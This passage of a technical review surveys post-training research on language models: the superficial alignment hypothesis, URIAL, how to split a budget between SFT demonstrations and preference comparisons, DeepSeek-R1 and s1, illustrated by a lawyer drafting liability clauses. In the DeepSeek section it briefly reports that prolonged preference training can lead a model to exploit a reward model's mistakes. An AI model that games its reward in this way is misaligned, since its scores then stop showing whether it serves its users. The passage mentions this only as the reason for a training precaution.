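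Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the idea token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant that Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts, always using its most likely next token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's token. The token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The words that carried information, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about a dog breed, were mostly the base model's top-ranked tokens.

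This is good evidence that the base model had the knowledge, but the percentages make the two models look closer than they are. In a 200-token answer, the 7.8% of tokens outside the base model's top three come to about 16. Each can have a probability of at most one in four, so the base model would produce all 16 less than once in four billion attempts. Other wordings might be just as good, but agreement on most tokens doesn't show that the base model is likely to produce good whole answers.

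A shifted token can also matter more than it appears to. Suppose the lawyer's clauses A and C are identical up to the point where A ends in a full stop and C continues with a comma and the exception for personal injury. If the base model prefers the full stop, the analysis records the comma as one changed token. After the comma, the base model may well write the exception unaided, so those tokens all count as unchanged. Yet the lawyer would have to reject the clause if it ended at the full stop.

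### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues next tried to do without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens before the user's question, consisting of general instructions and three example questions with carefully written answers. It resembles Anthropic's prompt of 14 conversations but is much shorter. The answers open in a friendly way, list their points in detail and end with a summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, states the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive.

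URIAL's designers chose this layout because ChatGPT and similar assistants often write in lists, which the designers say is presumably a result of training on human feedback. URIAL therefore needs no preference comparisons of its own, but it borrows a style that people had already favored in other developers' comparisons.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers on six qualities, including clarity, factuality and safety. With Llama-2 7B, a bare question-and-answer template scored an average of 2.90 out of 5, plain examples 3.18 and URIAL 4.33. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official fine-tuned versions did.

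*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models using MT-Bench, a popular test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL, Lin and colleagues (of 5) | Official version | URIAL, MT-Bench (of 10) | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
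| Llama-2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3 70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL comes close on the two models where Lin and colleagues had reported wins, but falls well behind on newer ones. Much of the shortfall is in the follow-up answers. With URIAL, whose prompt contains no follow-up questions, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues used a prompt with two-turn examples, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.71, still below the official version's 7.73. A few examples with follow-up questions helped a lot, as LIMA's 30 dialogues had.

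Some of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely next token and penalized repetition. With these settings, the base model of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's scores depended heavily on the settings, while the official fine-tuned model did about equally well under all of them.

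That matters for preference training, which needs different answers to compare. Always taking the most likely token gives the same answer every time, so a developer has to sample, and the base model was fragile when sampled.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples to see what the model learned from them. Deleting the questions but keeping URIAL's three answers hardly changed the first-question scores. Replacing the answers with ones from unrelated types of task cut Mistral 7B v0.2's score from 6.99 to 4.13, worse than with no examples. Using answers to other questions of the same type lowered it much less. So the model seems to learn mostly what an answer looks like, as the hypothesis predicts, although correct content helped too.

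Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Fine-tuning on the same data gave almost the same scores as prompting on first questions, as long as the data was good, but clearly better scores on follow-ups. Lin and colleagues name coding, mathematics and interactive agents as tasks that may still need fine-tuning.

### Style settles before reasoning does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) examined those tasks in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for four skills: school mathematics, programming, following instructions, and answering questions that take two steps of reasoning. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in finding that more of it helps. But their tests, unlike LIMA's, have right and wrong answers.

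GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers to mathematics and two-step questions by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 training examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling through 1,000 examples and on to the full training sets, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for two-step questions.

Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), with a different b for each model and task. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by a factor of 1.26. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the law must eventually break down, but there was no early plateau like LIMA's within the range tested.

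They then trained Llama-3 8B either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of the task at hand, and had GPT-4o choose between the answers using the instructions from *LIMA*:

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

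In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that got 85% of the problems wrong. LIMA's own results still have some value, since most people asking for a book club invitation care mainly about how it reads, and the judge did pick the more accurate model on two-step questions. But win rates on everyday prompts can't establish that a thousand examples are enough for tasks with a right answer.

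Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results are weaker evidence about where ability comes from because, as with reinforcement learning, one attempt per problem is not enough to distinguish a new skill from an old one that has become more reliable. They allow for both possibilities when they write that the models improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. The results also don't show that people have to write the extra examples, since a language model wrote most of the programming set, for instance.

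Their experiment on new facts is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a direct question about each of 100 news events that happened after its pretraining. The model then correctly answered 37% of the questions that needed the fact plus one further step, up from 12%. When they first trained it on two-step reasoning, with no new facts, it reached 55%, though many of the remaining errors came from invented details. So fine-tuning can add knowledge, and examples of how to reason help the model use it.

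### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Part of the disagreement is about words, because "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that performs it to a chosen standard:

> C(T_δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T
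>
> C(T_δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model with weights θ

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would be enormous, but one that can call on a language model may need little more than a good prompt. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks require a large program without the model and only a small one with it.

Nobody can compute either number exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. One contains a compressed prompt, another contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before use, and the third contains a small set of extra weights. The compression uses the model's predictions, so an answer the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, which is the SFT loss in different units.

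The programs were very short. Without one, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. In English-to-French translation, a program of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 22.6 to 34.4.

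Gaining the last few points could require a much longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, Olmo3 7B and SmolLM3 scored higher, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. On this account, post-training had already made the improvements that previously required long programs. However, their post-training included training data for both main tests, which may explain some of the effect.

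The measure partly reconciles LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues, because a few hundred bytes can get a model to a good score, while its best score may still require a very large amount of data. Whether that counts as superficial depends on the standard δ, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose.

The measure is seriously limited as a guide to whether to hire experts, because it counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A developer may need thousands of worked solutions to discover which 500 bytes to add to a model. The measure also requires a scoring function. For school mathematics this is an answer key, but for liability clauses a lawyer may have to do the scoring.

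A model can also hold information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. When Laubrock asked whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong, even though the truth could already be read from those base models' internal activity.

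Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, where it called human texts AI and AI texts human. This is a single-author preprint, and its German texts are not public. Still, it suggests that the hypothesis can be largely right about where knowledge comes from while post-training remains important, because a small set of examples can determine whether a model uses what it knows. Such a set can also make the model's answers worse on material the examples didn't cover, even when every label is correct.

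### Would comparisons have improved LIMA?

Zhou and colleagues never trained LIMA further on preference comparisons, so their results don't show whether a thousand good demonstrations make comparisons unnecessary. Comparing LIMA with DaVinci003 doesn't show this either, because the two models also differ in base model, data and developer. OpenAI did add RLHF after training InstructGPT on demonstrations, and it clearly helped.

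Llama-2 70B offers a closer match than DaVinci003, since the base model with URIAL roughly equaled the version Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. With Llama-3 70B, however, the official version did much better, and neither result shows how much Meta's demonstrations and preference comparisons each contributed. Separating their effects requires varying both on the same base model, as Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter later did in *Balancing the Budget*.

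LIMA might well have gained from preference comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response, so raters would have had better and worse responses to choose between. The critic adds the theoretical argument that a dishonest or abusive character could have written every one of LIMA's polite example answers, so the examples don't rule out such behavior. One commenter fairly replied that ruling it out was never part of the hypothesis. But LIMA's record on malicious prompts suggests that 13 examples of refusals left considerable room for other training to improve it.

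The lawyer's employer could probably train a model on a set like LIMA's to draft a clause on request, in a sensible layout, without going on to another question. Preference comparisons might then make it more reliable at this. But if the base model almost never writes the injury exception, a thousand forum answers on other subjects are unlikely to change that.

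## How should a fixed budget be split between writing and comparing?

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues considered a developer who wants to improve a base model at one task, has no data for it yet, and must decide how to split a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons.

### The experiments

The main runs used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples went to SFT and the rest to DPO. For instance, with a budget of 10,000 and an SFT share of 25%, the model trained first on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 comparisons. The study included more than 1,000 runs, counting those on smaller models from the same two families. Some of these runs replaced DPO with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from answers individually marked good or bad,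 and the results followed similar patterns.

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts | People's choices between summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to a reference |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated response to each prompt | The highest-rated response against the lowest-rated | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's response to a reference |
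| Following instructions | Answers by a language model | Pairs from the same public collection | Share of checkable instructions obeyed |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was right | Solutions by a fine-tuned Llama, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

Raghavendra and colleagues hired no specialists to write their data, so their results are evidence about whether a model needs demonstrations and how many, but not about whether a human expert has to write them.

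### When comparisons pull ahead

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew, mixes with more comparisons did better, and the researchers suggest around three comparisons for each demonstration.

On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The larger set had more of both, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain why it did no better. Models trained only with SFT kept improving as their data grew, but a few thousand comparisons seem to have provided most of the same improvement, after which another 13,750 demonstrations added very little.

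Two of the four tests are scored by which answer GPT-4o picks as better, which favors comparisons because they train a model to produce preferred answers. The mathematics test is scored against an answer key, and on it even the best mix of demonstrations and comparisons did only modestly better than SFT alone.

### Why comparisons alone failed at mathematics

Without SFT, the smallest models improved little or not at all on any task. With enough comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter Llama got better at summarizing and following instructions but barely improved at mathematics.

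Raghavendra and colleagues tested how little SFT would suffice by giving this model 10,000 examples and setting the SFT share to 10%, 1% or zero. In mathematics, training on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 comparisons worked far better than training on 10,000 comparisons alone. The researchers report that giving SFT less than a tenth of the budget improved performance by 15 to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K. Instruction following also improved, but more gradually.

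In one test problem, the goal is to find the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the right answer is $104.

| Training | Response to the boots problem | Average length over 50 problems (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The boots cost $200" | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 instead of adding it and gets $94 | 426 |
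| 10,000 comparisons | Sets the problem up wrongly, then repeats one line over and over | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer | 446 |

The training solutions averaged 457 characters. The researchers read 50 responses from each model and found that the base model often gave only a number or phrase, even when its instructions asked for numbered steps. Training on comparisons alone got it to write something like steps, but it did not reliably follow the format or get many more answers right.

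They attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the reference is the base model, which answers at once, the penalty makes it harder for training to change that behavior. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, the reference already works in steps, so DPO can improve the steps without moving the model far from it.

This is probably only part of the reason, because making departures cheaper by lowering β helped only slightly, with either 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons.

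The DPO loss suggests a second reason. To make the mathematics pairs, the researchers sampled solutions from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both solutions in a pair would usually begin with "Step 1". Because the loss depends only on how the two solutions differ, an identical opening cancels out, whatever the value of β. A comparison can then teach the model to prefer the right sum after "Step 1", but unlike SFT, it doesn't directly train the model to write "Step 1".

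The lawyer's comparisons can have the same gap. If both clauses on her screen open with the exception for personal injury, her choice between them doesn't directly train the model to include it.

Some pairs rewarded the format because GPT-4o scored layout as well as correctness, which may explain the partial steps. The learning rate could also have contributed, since it was ten times lower for DPO than for SFT and each comparison therefore moved the model less.

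The runs without SFT also relied on demonstrations, because the researchers used 1,000 solutions written by GPT-4o to ensure that the pairs contained worked solutions. A developer who sampled pairs from the base model would often have compared one bare number with another, and would probably have got even worse results. The small mixed budgets also relied on these uncounted demonstrations. A run with 125 demonstrations and 375 comparisons used pairs that had taken 1,000 demonstrations to prepare, more than its whole budget. SFT alone still gave better results at that scale, so for mathematics the advantage of starting with demonstrations may be larger than the study reports.

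All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. GPT-4o produced or scored the mathematics data and judged two of the other tasks, so its biases and errors affect three of the four tasks. DPO and KTO learn from a fixed set of answers, but methods that collect new comparisons as the model improves, as Anthropic did with its first assistant, might use a budget better.

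### How exact does the split have to be?

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied the same four tasks again with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They tested both DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They reused most of the earlier datasets, including the mathematics pairs, so their study extends the first one and is not an independent replication.

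Instead of looking for the best split, they measured how many splits are good enough. If P(r) is a model's score when SFT gets a share r of the budget, the near-optimal splits at a tolerance ε are those for which

> P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) · (the best score at any split)

With a tolerance of 10%, more than half of the possible splits were near-optimal on most tasks, typically 55% to 75%, for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. These figures cover only budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because results for smaller budgets were noisy. The exact ratio therefore seems to matter less than the earlier study's advice of three to one might suggest.

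But a tolerance of 10% can hide a large loss. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 after it. Ten percent below 2.3 is 2.07, so a split could lose roughly three-quarters of the improvement and still count as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that every split looks good when none helps much. Their summarization test is also weak because it measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference, so a better summary in different words gets no credit.

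An even split of the budget was a poor default at a stricter tolerance of 5%. It was near-optimal for Llama in 20% of cases on helpfulness and 40% on following instructions, and for Qwen in 60% on following instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend trying five splits on a small model, then training the large model with a split from the middle of the range that worked well. In the same three settings, splits that were near-optimal for the smallest model were also near-optimal for larger ones at least 90% of the time.

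They put the computing cost of such a trial at about $2, excluding the data. One of the five splits uses only demonstrations and another uses only comparisons, both at the full budget, so a developer would have to buy a full budget's worth of each kind to find out how much of each to buy. That hardly matters with cheap synthetic data, but with clauses written by a lawyer, the trial would use up more than the budget it was meant to divide. A developer could run the trial on model-written data instead, although nobody has shown that the best split for that data is also the best for experts' work.

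Both studies support starting with demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues varied the price of demonstrations, they dropped the no-SFT option because it consistently did worse than the others. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), brief SFT followed by a larger share of reinforcement learning gave the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar problems, though the models learned from task rewards instead of comparisons.

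### What an expert's hour buys

Most of these results count a demonstration and a comparison as one example each, which is reasonable only if they cost about the same. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they cite one estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example and another project's cost of $0.67 per comparison. They describe the ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1, but those figures give about 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. In either case, writing costs at most about twice as much as comparing, which is believable for short texts that need no special training.

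Specialist work can look very different. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the lawyer needs two hours to draft a good liability clause and fifteen minutes to compare two. Writing then costs eight times as much as comparing. If ρ is this price ratio and q is the share of examples that are demonstrations, then

> share of spending that goes to writing = ρq / (ρq + 1 − q)

| Demonstrations as a share of examples | Spending on writing at 1:1 | At 2:1 | At 8:1 |
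|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 73% |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 96% |

If the lawyer followed the advice to make a tenth of the examples demonstrations, she would spend nearly half of her time writing them. For 10,000 examples, she would spend 2,000 hours writing and 2,250 hours comparing.

The rule that SFT alone is best below 1,000 examples also becomes ambiguous. A budget of 1,000 hours is enough to write 500 clauses or make 4,000 comparisons, and only the first number falls below the threshold.

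When clauses take longer to write, the ones the model needs take up a larger share of the budget. Suppose it needs 100 clauses before comparisons become useful. At half an hour each, twice the time of a comparison, they take 50 of the 1,000 hours. At two hours each, they take 200.

The lawyer should spend her remaining hours on whichever kind of data improves the model more per hour. Suppose another clause improves it as much as four comparisons do. If writing a clause takes only as long as making two comparisons, she should keep writing. If it takes as long as making eight, she should stop after the first 100 clauses and spend the remaining 800 hours on 3,200 comparisons. In practice both kinds of data bring diminishing returns, so the switch would be less abrupt. But when clauses take a long time to write, that is a reason to write only as many as the model needs to get started, even though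 they will then take up a larger part of the budget.

Simulations support this, at least for cheaper tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results on mathematics and instruction following for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most of these ratios, comparisons were the better purchase after some initial SFT. Buying more demonstrations was better mainly when the budget was small or when writing was much cheaper than comparing. Wang and colleagues tested ratios from 1:1 to 10:1 and found that the range of near-optimal splits generally widened as writing became more expensive. But both teams assigned new prices to the same data. A clause that takes two hours to write may teach a model more than a school mathematics solution, or comparing two drafts of it carefully may take more than fifteen minutes. If the lawyer has to check every cross-reference in both drafts, comparing them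 could take as long as writing one, and the price advantage would disappear.

Language models can also do the comparing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a very large preference dataset, reports that labels from a language model guided by similar human-labeled examples often cost 10 to 100 times less than full human annotation. The same saving on the lawyer's comparisons would raise the price ratio of writing to comparing from 8:1 to between 80:1 and 800:1. These labels are only worth buying if the model can distinguish a cap based on the previous twelve months' fees from one based on the whole contract. A developer could also have a model write the clauses, which would make writing cheaper and lower the ratio.

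### What theory can say about the split

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field still lacks a systematic comparison of the two stages, especially a theoretical one. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) proves a result that fills part of this gap. It studies a system, such as a robot, that acts step by step in an environment. The system first imitates n expert demonstrations. Then, in each of T rounds, it tries two ways of behaving, and an expert says which attempt was better.

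The result concerns regret, which is the total amount by which the system's attempts fall short of the best possible behavior over all T rounds. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, regret is with high probability no more than

> √T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n·γ)

Here γ is the smallest nonzero probability that the expert reaches a particular situation and takes a particular action there. More demonstrations shrink both terms. With 1,000 comparisons, for example, going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 makes the first term about five times smaller.

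Demonstrations help because they narrow the search. From n demonstrations, the algorithm computes a set of behaviors centered on its imitation of the expert. This set very probably contains the expert's own behavior, and its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. During the comparisons, the algorithm tries only behaviors from this set, so it has fewer to tell apart and none can be very bad. This result makes more precise the idea that demonstrations make good answers common enough for comparisons to work on.

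The proof assumes that the expert's behavior is the best possible and that the system can represent it. It also assumes that the numbers of situations and actions are finite, and that γ is greater than zero. Choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores that are a weighted sum of known features.

The first assumption limits the theorem's use in setting budgets. Under it, no model can outperform the expert, so for a fixed number of comparisons, regret approaches zero as demonstrations increase. In language model training, comparisons are attractive partly because they can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations, and the theorem excludes that possibility.

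The bound also becomes very loose for text, where the situation at each step is everything written so far. Suppose the lawyer's clause has 20 places where she is equally likely to choose either of two wordings. Each complete version then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and γ can't be larger than that. The second term would not fall below √T until she had written about a million clauses. The theorem supports collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, but a developer can't use it to work out how many clauses to order.

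Macuglia and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small decision problems and two simulated control tasks, where it accumulated less regret than either imitation or preference learning alone. They also found that poorer demonstrations narrowed the search less, and that restricting the search too tightly could exclude the best behavior.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study this budget problem in *Labels or Preferences?*, but for statistical estimation rather than model training. A researcher has two AI-generated guesses for each item and can pay for the true value, or pay less to learn which guess is closer. Their example is rating how polite online requests are. If the guesses are 6 and 7 and a person says that 7 is closer, the true score could be anything above 6.5. They prove that the researcher must buy some true values, because without them the estimate may not approach the right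 answer however many comparisons the researcher buys. Beyond that, comparisons are worth buying only if the information they add justifies their price.

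## Do reasoning models still need written solutions to start from?

In the budget experiments, comparisons improved mathematics little until the model had trained on some written solutions. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, seemed to show that such solutions were unnecessary. It describes R1-Zero, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems through reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference comparisons. Its training used verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program computes by matching a final answer or running code on test cases.

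### Learning only from right and wrong

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt, giving equal weight to a correct answer and to use of the tags, and DeepSeek trained the model on these rewards with GRPO. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 questions.

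During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek combined several attempts at each problem. Both scores were well above the average human competitor's. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

The company also argues that demonstrations can hinder learning. Solutions that people write "often omit critical reasoning components" such as checking, so a model that imitates them may learn to skip it too. The lawyer's finished clause likewise doesn't show the draft she threw away, or how she noticed that the draft had capped liability for personal injury.

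R1-Zero still learned from written solutions, because its base model was pretrained on them. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a significant volume of worked reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add these on purpose.

The base model also started with a score of 15.6%, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer. The true share would be lower because successes cluster on the easier problems. In the worked example, by contrast, the correct liability clause came up once in a thousand attempts.

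Someone also had to supply a correct answer for each mathematics question and test cases for each programming task. DeepSeek concludes that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power are the key, rather than large-scale human annotation. Experts can contribute to the questions and the checker, and an answer key is far shorter than a set of full solutions.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing and open-domain question answering, which its rewards had not covered.

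### What R1's cold start added

DeepSeek's next model, R1, began with a cold start, a small round of SFT on "thousands" of examples to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a second and much larger round of SFT, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
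|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval, following checkable instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a model's preferences on chat prompts | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

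The cold-start examples alone raised the model's AIME score about 70% of the way from the base model's 15.6% to R1-Zero's 77.9%. They also greatly improved instruction following, while the reinforcement learning on reasoning hardly changed it. We would expect this if demonstrations teach behavior that a check on the final answer doesn't measure.

After the cold start and reasoning RL, R1 still scored below R1-Zero on both mathematics tests. This doesn't clearly support DeepSeek's warning about demonstrations, because two other differences in training may have lowered R1's scores. During this stage, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which it found slightly lowered performance. It also limited R1's attempts to 32,768 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's scores had jumped when DeepSeek raised that limit to 65,536.

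By the end of training, R1 was 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and 9.3 points behind on CNMO. So the demonstrations did little for final accuracy on problems with checkable answers. They were more useful for making a strong reasoning model readable and helpful.

Experts may not have written those demonstrations. The paper's main text describes the style of the cold-start examples, a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", but not who wrote them. It also reports that R1 inherited its reasoning ability from R1-Zero and that DeepSeek used reasoning R1-Zero discovered to train other models. This suggests that people mostly selected or restyled reasoning that a model had written, though the main text doesn't give the proportions.

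The second SFT round relied more clearly on selection. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now also covers R1, the model generated candidate answers and DeepSeek kept the best. DeepSeek then added non-reasoning data, bringing the set to about 800,000 examples.

DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using its own DeepSeek-V3 to judge which was better. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

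DeepSeek still paid people to create supervised data for tasks without a reliable automatic signal, and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on those tasks. It gives writing as an example of a task where such a signal is hard to build. The same is true of the liability clause, since no program can test whether it holds up in court.

### A thousand hard problems

A model can also learn to reason from demonstrations without reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, and confirmed experimentally that each criterion mattered. On competition mathematics, their model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by up to 27%.

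The researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned. If it went on too long, they inserted the marker that ends its reasoning. If it was about to stop too soon, they added "Wait", which often led it to find and fix a mistake. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain was just two more correct answers, but it required no new demonstrations.

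A model, rather than a person, wrote the reasoning used in s1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it came from Google's Gemini, and a later version, s1.1, replaced it with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. *LIMO* (2025), subtitled "Less is More for Reasoning", also argues for small training sets.

Muennighoff and colleagues show that a thousand well-chosen questions are enough when a strong model can already answer them, not that a thousand expert solutions are enough. Choosing a hard question takes much less work than solving it. At two hours each, the lawyer would need 2,000 hours to draft 1,000 clauses, but she might pick out 1,000 difficult drafting instructions from her firm's files in a week or two. Her selection would help only if some model could draft those clauses well and someone could tell the good drafts from the bad ones.

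*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. That may well be right, but s1 is a weak test of it. Its starting model had already been post-trained, so the thousand examples added to whatever it had learned there. The examples also reflected some of Gemini's ability. Deliberately damaging a small set of demonstrations is a better way to find out what they contribute.

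### What a cold start passes on

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

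The researchers looked for four habits in the models' working: checking results, abandoning failing approaches, setting subgoals, and reasoning backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before reinforcement learning, especially the first two, while Llama showed little sign of them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in successful attempts, so there was less for it to strengthen in Llama.

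They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and fine-tuned the models on those solutions before reinforcement learning. After this, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. As controls, they tried solutions with empty reasoning and solutions with meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning. Llama scored only about 30 to 35% with either, so longer output alone was not enough.

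Llama did just as well after training on only wrong solutions as it did after training on correct ones, as long as the wrong solutions showed the same habits. For this purpose, the person or model writing the demonstrations didn't need to be able to solve the puzzle.

Such habits can also be taught during pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics rich in these habits, and Llama again kept up with Qwen. The same amount of mathematics without the habits brought only limited improvement. But a Qwen model had first rewritten the web pages as questions followed by thoughts and answers, which made them look a lot like demonstrations.

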